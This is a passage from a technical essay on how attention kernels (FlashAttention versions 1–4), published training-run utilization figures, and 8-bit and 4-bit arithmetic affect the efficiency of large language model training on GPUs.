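2. **Running softmax.** A softmax needs the sum over the whole row, which the kernel has not yet seen. For each row it therefore keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials relative to m, and a partial output. When a later block contains a larger score m′, the kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by exp(m − m′) and carries on.
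3. **Recomputation.** The backward pass needs P again. The kernel saves only the output and the row statistics, and recomputes each small square of S and P when it needs it.

A small example, with powers of two instead of exponentials, shows that the running softmax is exact. Suppose a row has scores 1 and 3 in its first block and 5 in its second. After the first block, the running maximum m is 3 and the sum is 2⁻² + 2⁰ = 1.25. The second block increases m from 3 to 5, so the kernel multiplies 1.25 by 2⁻² and adds 2⁰, which gives 1.3125. Computing the row all at once gives 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻² + 2⁰, which is also 1.3125.

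Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention against standard attention on an A100, using GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens per sequence. FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the combined time for the forward and backward passes from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although recomputation increased the number of operations by 13%. At 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second, the A100 would need 20 to 27 milliseconds to move the original 40.3 gigabytes, so memory traffic accounts for at least about half of the standard program's time.

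### Version 2: better use of the A100

FlashAttention-2 was written to fix inefficiencies in the original FlashAttention, not to suit a new chip. Dao reported that the original reached 30–50% of the A100's peak in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. He attributed the gap to how the kernel divided its work.

The A100's specialised matrix units perform 312 trillion operations per second, but the chip manages only 19.5 trillion of any other kind, so an operation outside a matrix product takes sixteen times as long. This was part of the problem with the first version of FlashAttention, which divided the partial output by the running sum after every block. FlashAttention-2 divides only once, at the end.

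Long texts also left much of the chip idle because the first version ran each head of each sequence on a single multiprocessor. Dao's longest benchmark, a single sequence of 16,000 tokens with 16 heads, would have used at most 16 of the 108 multiprocessors. Version 2 also divides each sequence among multiprocessors. Within each multiprocessor, it splits the queries among groups of threads, where version 1 split the keys and values, so the groups no longer need to add up partial results through on-chip memory. Together these changes made the kernel about twice as fast, and the forward pass reached up to 230 TFLOP/s, or 73% of peak.

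### Version 3: work that overlaps on the H100

Dao also ran version 2 unchanged on an H100, where it reached up to 335 TFLOP/s, about 34% of peak. He expected that using the chip's new instructions would make it another 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later, Shah and colleagues reported 35% utilization for version 2 on the H100. Their new version was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass.

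The most important new feature was asynchrony. On an H100, a group of threads can start a matrix product and do other work until the result is ready. A separate unit can also copy data from memory while the threads keep working. Version 2 used the A100's instructions and waited for each product to finish before starting the softmax.

The matrix units' wait for exponentials had become long because the H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. With a head dimension of 128, the forward pass has 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the matrix units are about 256 times as fast, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. If the two run in turn, utilization of the matrix units cannot exceed 67%.

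FlashAttention-3 runs the matrix products and the softmax at the same time. Some groups of threads only load data. The others take turns, so that one group computes its softmax while another runs its matrix product. This raised speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s in a typical case. Each of these groups can also start computing the attention scores for its next block before it has finished the current one. The best 16-bit result was 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of peak. The 8-bit version came close to 1,200 TFLOP/s, about 61% of the higher 8-bit peak. Matrix products take half as long in 8-bit, but the softmax's exponentials don't get faster, so the two now take the same time.

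### Version 4: the units that Blackwell left unchanged

The same problem appeared on Blackwell at 16-bit precision. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) lists what each multiprocessor on a B200 can do per clock cycle and how many cycles each of its units would spend on a block of 128 queries and 128 keys.

| Unit | H100, per cycle | B200, per cycle | Forward, cycles on B200 | Backward, cycles on B200 |
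|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 4,096 operations | 8,192 operations | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Exponential unit | 16 exponentials | 16 exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| On-chip shared memory | 128 bytes | 128 bytes | 768 | 3,328 |

Only the matrix units became faster, so the exponentials in the forward pass now take as long as the matrix products. The backward pass has five matrix products where the forward pass has two, and reading their inputs from shared memory takes 30% longer than computing them. Even if the reads and the computation overlapped perfectly, the backward pass could not exceed 77% of the matrix units' peak speed.

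For the forward pass, Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials off the exponential unit. The kernel splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which it gets by shifting bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a cubic polynomial. The chip's ordinary multiply-add units can evaluate the polynomial while the exponential unit computes the other entries. The approximation is far less accurate than the exponential unit's result, but rounding to 16-bit removes nearly all of the difference. The kernel uses it for only 10–25% of the entries because it needs extra registers (the small stores that hold a thread's working numbers). That cuts the exponential unit's time from 1,024 cycles to between 768 and 922.

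The new kernel also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax. It rescales the old output only when the maximum has risen enough to change the scale by more than a factor of 256. After smaller rises, the numbers stay in a safe range, and the final division still gives the right result.

The kernel's backward pass uses two hardware features new in Blackwell. Each multiprocessor has 256 kilobytes of "tensor memory", where matrix units can write their results directly instead of going through shared memory or registers. Two blocks of threads can also cooperate on one matrix product, each loading half of one input. Pairing blocks this way lowers the shared-memory time from 3,328 to 2,688 cycles, 5% more than the matrix products take.

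Version 4 reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, which Zadouri and colleagues give as 71% of the B200's peak.

### Three level figures and a factor of 3.6

FlashAttention versions 2, 3 and 4 reached at most 73%, 75% and 71% of peak theoretical throughput on the chips they targeted. Judged by these percentages alone, attention software would appear to have hardly improved between 2023 and 2026.

Version 2's results on the H100 show how fast the older program runs on the newer chip. The same comparison can't be made for the move from the H100 to the B200, because version 3 relies on matrix instructions that Blackwell, the B200's architecture, dropped. Version 2 does run on the B200, and NVIDIA reports that version 4 is 3.6 times as fast as version 2 there in the forward pass at 32,768 tokens. NVIDIA also reports a peak of 1,605 TFLOP/s for version 4. If version 4 reached that peak in this test, version 2 ran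 at about 446 TFLOP/s, or 20% of the chip's peak. This estimate is inferred from the two published figures, and it is too high if version 4 reached its peak at another length.

| Move | Before | Old version on new GPU | New version on new GPU | Loss × recovery | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2, both on A100 | 50% | 50% | 73% | 1.00 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Version 2 on A100 to version 3 on H100 | 73% | 35% | 75% | 0.48 × 2.1 | 1.03 |
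| Version 3 on H100 to version 4 on B200 | 75% | does not run | 71% | – | 0.95 |
| Version 2 on A100 to version 4 on B200 | 73% | about 20% | 71% | 0.27 × 3.6 | 0.97 |

From the A100 to the B200, peak throughput rose by a factor of 7.2. Attention with the best available kernel became 7.0 times as fast, but with the 2023 kernel it would have become only about 1.9 times as fast. The remaining factor of 3.6 is software recovery, which does not appear in the utilization figures. This factor already includes the gain from version 3, so multiplying it by the 2.1 in the second row would count that gain twice.

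These factors are approximate because each percentage is a best case, and the best cases may come from different text lengths and head sizes. When Shah and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3 under the same settings, the recovery was at most a factor of 2.0 in the forward pass and 1.75 in the backward pass. For version 4, NVIDIA reports a 3.15-fold gain in the backward pass.

The 3.6 figure also depends on using version 2 as the baseline. NVIDIA's own attention library, cuDNN, had a Blackwell kernel that was only 10–30% slower than version 4, and it later caught up by adopting many of the same techniques. The recovery therefore reflects the value of Blackwell-specific software in general, only part of which came from Dao's group. A direct translation of version 3 would probably have recovered some of the loss too. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated such a translation by replacing version 3's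 instructions with Blackwell equivalents. Version 4 was still faster in the simulation because it works on larger blocks and separates its stages more fully. *GPU-Tile-Sim* had no B200 measurements of its own, so the simulator could be checked only against the published results for version 4.

Attention on the B200 has kept getting faster. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average gain of 7.3% over version 4 across 24 cases, partly from removing the running corrections where the scores allow it. NVIDIA's newer B300 computes 32 exponentials per cycle in each multiprocessor, twice as many as the B200 (*FLAMIA*, 2026). 16-bit attention therefore has much less need for the polynomial, but 4-bit matrix products run four times as fast as 16-bit ones on the B200. At that rate, the products in the table's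 forward pass would take 256 cycles, while the exponentials would take 512 even on the B300.

### Attention as part of a training step

A faster attention kernel speeds up only the part of the training step that attention occupies. If attention takes a share f of the step and the new kernel is k times as fast, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f / k]

If attention takes 20% of the step time and its kernel becomes three times as fast, the whole step speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.80 + 0.067) = 1.15. This shortens training by about 13%, and even an infinitely fast kernel could not shorten it by more than 20%.

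Dao's measurements of whole models fit this pattern. On eight A100s, replacing version 1 with version 2 sped up a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 4% on 2,000-token sequences (from 189 to 196 TFLOP/s per GPU) and by 29% on 8,000-token sequences (from 170 to 220). If the kernel itself was twice as fast in both cases, attention had taken about 7% of the step time for the shorter sequences and 45% for the longer ones. His best result, 225 TFLOP/s or 72% MFU for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, is too high because his formula counts every pair of tokens, while a language model uses only earlier tokens and the kernel skips most of the other pairs. If the model has GPT-3's published dimensions for that size, counting only the required half of the pairs lowers its MFU to about 60%.

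The objection therefore holds for the size of the gain, but the share f itself depends on the kernel. Suppose attention makes up an eighth of a model's required operations on a B200 and everything else runs at 60% of peak. The times below are multiples of what the whole step would take at the peak rate:

- With version 2 at 20%: 0.125 / 0.20 + 0.875 / 0.60 = 0.63 + 1.46 = 2.08, an MFU of 48%.
- With version 4 at 71%: 0.125 / 0.71 + 0.875 / 0.60 = 0.18 + 1.46 = 1.63, an MFU of 61%.

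With the old kernel, attention would take 30% of the time for an eighth of the operations. Replacing it makes the step 27% faster, which is far less than the kernel's own speedup of 3.6 times but still equivalent to having a quarter more chips. Utilization over a whole run could hide gains as large as those in attention only if the matrix and communication programs went through similar losses and recoveries, and no comparable series of measurements exists for those programs.

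Every version of these kernels computes the same attention function, up to rounding, so the speedup counts as compute, although Dao's papers call the kernels algorithms. The speedup can still affect measures of algorithmic progress if a developer uses it to train on longer texts. Dao estimated that version 2 allows training on 16,000 tokens at a time for the same price as 8,000 before. In the original FlashAttention paper, longer texts lowered GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 0.7. The six-operation rule leaves out attention, so a study that relies on it would count no extra operations for a model trained on longer texts and would attribute the improvement to better algorithms.

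## Published utilization of large training runs since 2019

The evidence for whole training runs is less direct than for attention kernels. Nobody has trained the same large model on every generation of chip, so the published figures come from different developers using different models and machines. In February 2026, a reader replying to Byrnes's essay listed five of these figures to argue that utilization "has barely changed": 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest is less than twice the lowest. The reader concluded that most optimization at scale only offsets growing communication overhead.

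### Checking and extending the list

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) introduced NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training software in a paper of the same name. They measured 39 TFLOP/s, or 30% of peak, for a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single V100, where no time is lost to communication between GPUs. Their largest run trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s and reached 15,100 TFLOP/s in total, or 29.5 per GPU, which is 23% of the same peak of about 130 TFLOP/s. The software recomputed the intermediate results of every layer, so if the total includes that extra work, the MFU was nearer 17%.

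*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made model FLOPs utilization (MFU) a standard measure, reports an MFU of 46.2% for Google's 540-billion-parameter model on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) was higher, at 57.8%, because it includes recomputation. The paper also gives the MFU of three earlier models: 21.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 32.5% for DeepMind's Gopher, and 30.2% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

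*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilization of 43%, 41% and 38% for three training configurations of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The 43% was measured on 8,192 H100s. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, reports 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. That figure comes from a benchmark of a standard 175-billion-parameter model, not ByteDance's production run. The system processed 1.984 million tokens per second, which implies a similar utilization of 54.3%, counting six operations per parameter per token and assuming the A100's peak speed.

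Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) does not report a utilization percentage, so readers have to infer one. It gives a speed of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Behemoth, a sparse model that was still training on 32,000 GPUs, but does not name the chip. If the chips were H100s, this speed is 39% of the 16-bit peak, though the run used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, report 52% of peak for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Their formula counts the recomputed forward pass, so this is an HFU, and the MFU would be about 39%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) covers a sparse model that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink connections to comply with export rules. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilization of about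 21% for a smaller project. The table also includes Olmo 3, Mecellem and Beam from earlier sections.

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilization | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 1.2B | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% | Share of peak, no network |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3B | 2019 | 512 V100s | 23% | Derived from total speed |
| GPT-3, 175B | 2020 | V100s | 21.3% | MFU, calculated by the PaLM team |
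| Megatron-LM, 1T | 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% | HFU in a benchmark |
| Gopher, 280B | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3s | 32.5% | MFU, calculated by the PaLM team |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530B | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 30.2% | MFU, calculated by the PaLM team |
| PaLM, 540B | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46.2% | MFU |
| MegaScale, 175B | 2024 | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 55.2% | MFU in a benchmark |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% | MFU |
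| DeepSeek-V3, sparse | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39–44% | MFU against the 16-bit peak; two ways of counting attention |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, sparse | 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 39% | Derived from speed, against the H100's 16-bit peak |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 2025 | – | 41% | MFU |
| Mecellem, 1.7B | 2026 | Up to 400 H100s | 20–21% | Median MFU, without time for saving and validation |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% | Average MFU |
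| Beam, sparse | 2026 | 6,144 B300s | 21% | MFU in steady running, without the core attention operations |

### How the starting run decides the trend

Utilization in the longer list varies by more than a factor of two. MegaScale's was 2.6 times GPT-3's. Whether utilization has risen depends on which run the comparison starts from. In the next table, every comparison ends with Llama 4, at 39.4%.

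| Starting run | Starting utilization | Llama 4 relative to it | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, one V100, 2019 | 30% | 1.31 | +5% |
| Megatron-LM, 512 V100s, 2019 | 22.7% | 1.74 | +10% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 21.3% | 1.85 | +13% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 46.2% | 0.85 | −5% |

The end point matters just as much. If the series ends with Beam's 21%, the whole gain since GPT-3 disappears.

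Among the 22 models in Epoch AI's data with a utilization estimate, utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 per year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch AI left this weak upward trend out of its breakdown of compute growth. Over six years, the trend would compound to a factor of about 1.8, and the ends of the interval to 1.0 and about 3.0, so the estimate is compatible with anything from no change to a tripling.

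Utilization has changed little among large dense models since 2022, most of which fall between 38% and 55%, but it rose substantially in the years before. PaLM's utilization was more than twice GPT-3's, though on a different kind of chip. Utilization also rose on the same kind of chip. Megatron-Turing NLG ran at 30.2% on 2,240 A100s, and Korthikanti and colleagues later reached 54.2% with a model of the same size on the same number of A100s. Better software must explain most of that difference.

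Faster chips and larger clusters can both lower utilization when the software stays the same, as earlier sections showed, so even flat utilization could reflect better software. The combined peak rate grew about 475-fold between the 512 V100s of 2019 and Llama 4's cluster, if the newer chips were H100s. MegaScale's developers measured both the loss from using a larger cluster and the gain from new software.

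### Inside MegaScale

Jiang and colleagues built MegaScale on top of Megatron-LM and ran both systems on the same clusters. With the total batch fixed at 6,144 sequences, Megatron-LM's utilization fell from 48.7% on 3,072 GPUs to 41.2% on 12,288. MegaScale reached 55.2% on the larger cluster. In the terms of the first section:

0.85 (loss from a cluster four times as large) × 1.34 (recovery from new software) = 1.13

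A developer who moved from 3,072 GPUs to the larger cluster and switched from Megatron-LM to MegaScale at the same time would have seen utilization rise by 13%, although the new software raised it by 34% on the larger cluster. Most of the software's gain did not depend on the larger cluster, since MegaScale was already 21% faster than Megatron-LM on 3,072 GPUs. The MegaScale team had chosen its baseline version of Megatron-LM months earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of what NVIDIA's software could do by the time of publication.

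To find out where the gain came from, the team added the changes one at a time on 256 GPUs. The baseline was 47.7%.

| Change | How it works | MFU after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel transformer block | Attention and the feed-forward step take the same input, so they can run side by side | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Sliding-window attention | Each token attends only to a fixed number of nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.0 |
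| Overlap in tensor parallelism | Large multiplications run in small pieces while other pieces travel | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Overlap in pipeline parallelism | Sending no longer waits for receiving | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| Overlap in data parallelism | GPUs fetch the first parameters while they load data | 59.5% | 1.5 |
| Efficient operators | FlashAttention-2 and merged kernels for small operations | 61.2% | 1.7 |
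| Miscellaneous | Faster data loading and removal of code that caused delays | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| LAMB optimizer | A different update rule tolerates a batch three times as large | 65.3% | 3.0 |

Three of these changes alter what the GPUs compute. The parallel block and the sliding window change the model's architecture, and LAMB changes the training method. Together they raised utilization by a factor of 1.17. The other five changes, which don't affect the mathematics, raised it by another factor of 1.17, for a total gain of 1.37. The sliding window's share may be partly an artefact. If the formula still counted the token pairs that the window skips, MFU would rise without the chips doing more work.

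Changes to the model or the training method can raise utilization but still waste compute if the model learns less from each operation. The team checked for this on a 13-billion-parameter model. The new architecture had a training loss (prediction error on the training text) comparable to the original's over more than 100 billion tokens. With the LAMB optimizer and a batch four times as large, the loss matched the usual optimizer's after about 250 billion tokens. The team did not repeat these comparisons at 175 billion parameters, so the changes could still slightly reduce quality at that size.

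The total of 17.6 points also overstates MegaScale's advantage, because the last step enlarges the batch, which would have helped the baseline too. Megatron-LM reached 53.0% on the same 256 GPUs with the larger batch, so MegaScale's speedup falls from 1.37 times to 1.23 times at equal batch size.

In longer runs, utilization gradually fell even though the time for each GPU's own computation stayed constant. At the end of every step, the GPUs combine their results and must wait for the slowest one. Small irregularities, such as the programming language clearing unused memory, delayed different GPUs at different times, and the gaps between them widened as training went on. Utilization held steady after the engineers changed or removed the code responsible. They also found that certain machines took about 10% longer than the rest to do the same computation, and removing these machines raised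 MFU by about 0.7%.

### Inside Llama 3.1

Meta's engineers used the same total batch, about 16 million tokens, in all three configurations of Llama 3.1 405B.

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per copy | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

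Doubling the cluster in the second row doubled the number of copies and halved the work for each. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, that smaller batch per copy explains the fall from 43% to 41%. The reason lies mainly in the pipeline's idle time. Relative to the time spent computing, Meta gives it as

(P − 1) / (V × M)

Here P is the number of GPUs in the pipeline, V is the number of separate stages on each GPU, and M is the number of small batches that pass through in one step. P was 16. The model has 126 layers, and the engineers left one layer out of the first stage and one out of the last. That makes 128 places for 16 GPUs, so V is 8 if each stage holds one layer. If each small batch is one sequence, then:

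- On 8,192 GPUs, idle time was 15 / (8 × 32) = 5.9% of computing time.
- On 16,384 GPUs, it was 15 / (8 × 16) = 11.7%.
- Predicted utilization on the larger cluster was 43% × 1.059 / 1.117 = 40.8%.

The result agrees with the measured 41%. Utilization fell because the total batch stayed fixed as the cluster grew, as in the strong-scaling experiments of Fernandez and colleagues. The drop was much smaller here because the cluster only doubled and each copy of the model still had 16 sequences to process.

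The pipeline formula predicts no further loss in the third row, because each copy still processed 16 sequences. Meta does not explain why utilization fell to 38%. In this stage, the engineers split each sequence among 16 GPUs, a technique called context parallelism. Each GPU must collect the keys and values from the other 15 before finishing its attention step, and this transfer does not overlap with computation. Meta describes the delay as small, because the model shares keys and values among many heads, so there are few to send.

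A more likely cause is that attention made up a larger share of the work. With the model's width of 16,384, attention to earlier tokens makes up about 4% of the required operations at 8,192 tokens per sequence and about 40% at 131,072. FlashAttention-2's best utilization on an H100 is about 35%, as given in the previous section. If attention ran at 35% and everything else at the 41% in the second row, the whole step would run at 1 / (0.40 / 0.35 + 0.60 / 0.41) ≈ 38%. The exact match is partly coincidental, since Meta may have used a different kernel, and attention was restricted to tokens within the same document, which reduces the attention work. But longer sequences alone could account for a drop of this size, without any part of the software becoming less efficient.

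Throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat.

### Differences in counting

A run's MFU depends heavily on how attention is counted. DeepSeek-V3's training run had an MFU of 43.7% if the formula counts every pair of tokens and 38.9% if it counts only the pairs the model needs. The six-operation rule, which ignores attention, gives about 35%, based on DeepSeek's 272.8 billion tokens per day and the model's 37 billion active parameters. The range across these three values is wider than the gap between Llama 3.1's best and worst configurations. For Llama 3.1's long-context stage, ignoring attention would remove about 40% of the operation count and lower MFU from 38% to roughly 23%.

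A developer who calculated utilization using the peak rate for matrices that are half zeros, instead of the peak rate for dense matrices, would report half the true figure. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* avoids this error by halving NVIDIA's advertised rate for a GB200 rack, as specified in NVIDIA's note.

Sparse models are hard to compare with dense ones, even when utilization is calculated the same way. They do less arithmetic for the data they move, so lower utilization does not necessarily mean worse engineering. During DeepSeek-V3's training, up to 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors handled communication instead of arithmetic, and the GPUs spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second step idle in the pipeline. To reduce network traffic, DeepSeek's engineers grouped the model's 256 experts by node and allowed each token to use experts on at most four nodes, so that it crossed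 the slow network at most four times instead of eight. Developers accept lower utilization from sparse models because these models need fewer operations to reach the same performance. As more results for sparse models are published, average reported utilization can fall even as training becomes cheaper.

Reported utilization also depends on the period measured. *EngGPT2* reports a peak of 31% in the most efficient segments and an average of 21% over the 23-day main phase. A later phase on 64 GPUs ran at about 8%, which the developers attribute to extra data-dependent processing. Developers could therefore truthfully report any of three figures for the same project, the highest almost four times the lowest.

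### Time lost to failures

An MFU measured during steady running excludes downtime. In most large runs, one faulty GPU stops all the others, so interruptions become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3.1's training, of which 47 were planned maintenance. About 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, or about one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites this record as a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the average interval for all 466 interruptions.

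Despite these interruptions, Meta kept the share of elapsed time spent on useful training above 90%, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Jiang and colleagues also report a share above 90% for a production run of several weeks with over 100 restarts. Their system took less than 10 minutes on average to find a fault and up to 15 more to catch up from the last saved state. A hundred such interruptions would take at most about 42 hours, or 8% of a three-week run. A later ByteDance system reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Beam's 77% is well below these, but its developers also subtract time the GPUs spent on other purposes.

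Older runs could lose far more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions a run that took about 57 days when its MFU implied about 25. It also notes that Meta's OPT-175B, trained on 992 A100s, had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, or one for every 8,300 GPU-hours, compared with one for every 45,600 in Llama 3.1's training. At OPT's rate, Llama 3.1's cluster would have stopped every half hour, and if recoveries had taken as long as MegaScale's, it would have made almost no progress.

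Part of this fivefold improvement came from newer chips, as *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s run about twice as long between failures as A100s. The rest probably reflects better operations, although the two projects may not have counted interruptions the same way. Work on reliability follows the pattern Byrnes described, since engineers had to improve reliability greatly just to keep a larger cluster running, and MFU does not measure these improvements.

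### Who publishes

Developers choose whether to disclose utilization, so the published figures depend partly on their reasons for disclosing. Since PaLM, every figure in the table has come from a developer that releases model weights or from a paper about a training system. Developers who publish systems papers have an incentive to show their best configuration, as in MegaScale's benchmark. Smaller teams, such as those behind Mecellem and EngGPT2, publish lower figures, often as part of a general account of the computing they used. The low values for 2026 don't establish that utilization fell across the industry, because they come from two small projects and one sparse model. Utilization at developers that publish neither weights nor systems research could be well above or below this range.

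## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Most of the arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth used 8-bit numbers, but their utilization figures above use the 16-bit peak. The choice of peak matters because a chip can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers have made training faster, and it is hard to say whether to credit the chips or the training methods.

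### Why shorter numbers are faster and less accurate

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size, and fraction bits that set its precision. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and the 4-bit format E2M1 has two and one. Apart from the sign, E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

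Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Memory and network links also carry twice as many numbers per second when each number has half as many bits. Peak speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved, though designers can choose a different ratio. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA report, lists 4-bit matrix multiplication as four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

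Short number formats cover a narrow range, so programs divide each group of numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest one to the top of the range. For example, the positive values in a 4-bit format may run from 0.5 to 6. If 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are in a group with an outlier of 12, the scale factor is 2. The smallest nonzero value the group can represent is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, and all three small values round to zero. In a group of their own, they would have a scale factor of 0.05 and become exactly 2, 4 and 6. Smaller groups lose less information, but they require the chip to compute and apply more scale factors.

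### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

NVIDIA's software library had supported 8-bit training for some time, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that no open-source large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers made it work on a model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

- **Small scaling groups.** Each token's activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) share a scale factor in groups of 128. The parameters share one in blocks of 128 × 128.
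- **More precise sums.** Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and in 8-bit mode the H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel moves the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 terms and adds it up there in 32 bits. It applies the scale factors at the same time, while another group of threads keeps the matrix units busy.
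- **Higher precision for sensitive parts.** Attention, normalization, the input and output layers and the step that chooses experts stay in 16 or 32 bits. The optimizer's master copy of the parameters and the accumulated gradients (the adjustments calculated in the backward pass) stay in 32.

Earlier 8-bit schemes used a format with more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits in the backward pass, because gradients vary widely in size. DeepSeek scaled values in small groups, so it could use the more precise E4M3 format throughout. The chips also sent activations to the experts in 8 bits, which halved that traffic, but returned the results in 16 bits.

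The developers tested the recipe on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, a difference they consider within the normal randomness of training.

In theory, 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix products. Whole training steps gain less, as the H100 benchmarks that Patel and Nishball reported make clear:

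- Llama 3 70B on 64 GPUs ran at 54.5% of the 16-bit peak or 38.1% of the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit version was therefore 2 × 38.1 / 54.5 = 1.40 times as fast.
- Llama 3.1 405B ran at about 54% and 43%, which makes the 8-bit version 1.59 times as fast.

Utilization fell by 30% for the smaller model and 20% for the larger one, although training became much faster. If 8-bit arithmetic halved the time for some operations and left the rest unchanged, those operations had taken 57% of the time of a 16-bit training step in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. The true shares are probably higher, because converting numbers to 8 bits also takes time.

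### Llama 4's two utilization figures

If Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on H100s, the training speed of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU was 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak, but 20% of its 8-bit peak of 1,978 TFLOP/s.

The 39% figure is useful for comparing Llama 4 with 16-bit runs because it puts the work each GPU did per second on a common scale. The 20% figure is closer to the share of the chip's 8-bit capacity that Meta used. By the first measure, Llama 4 is similar to Llama 3.1, which reached 380–430 TFLOP/s per H100 in 16-bit. Meta seems to have gained no raw speed per GPU from 8-bit arithmetic, but the comparison is unfair to Llama 4, which is a sparse model and ran on at least twice as many GPUs.

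An outsider who did not know the actual speed might assume a typical utilization of 40% and apply it to the 8-bit peak. That would give 791 TFLOP/s per GPU and double the estimate of Llama 4's training compute.

### What 4-bit training needs

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support two main 4-bit formats, both of which store each number as E2M1. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale factor that must be a power of two, so in the worst case a block cannot use the values 4 and 6. In NVFP4, only 16 numbers share a scale factor, which can take values between the powers of two, and the whole matrix shares a second, 32-bit scale factor.

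Finer scaling isn't enough by itself. The NVFP4 report adds four techniques:

1. **Some layers stay in 16-bit.** Training diverged when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters) used 4 bits. The engineers recommend leaving about 15% of these layers at higher precision, most of them at the end of the network.
2. **Hadamard transforms spread out outliers.** The transform replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. If the program applies it to both inputs of a matrix product, the two transforms cancel and the product is unchanged apart from rounding.
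3. **Gradients round at random.** The value 2.25 lies between 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, and such errors can build up over many steps. Stochastic rounding gives 3 a quarter of the time, so the average is right.
4. **Parameters share scale factors in square blocks.** The backward pass reads the parameter matrix in the other direction. If each row had its own scale factors, the two passes would round the same parameter differently, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different model. A 16 × 16 block rounds the same way in both directions.

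Removing any one of these techniques from a partly trained 12-billion-parameter model, or reducing the number of 16-bit layers, increased its loss.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

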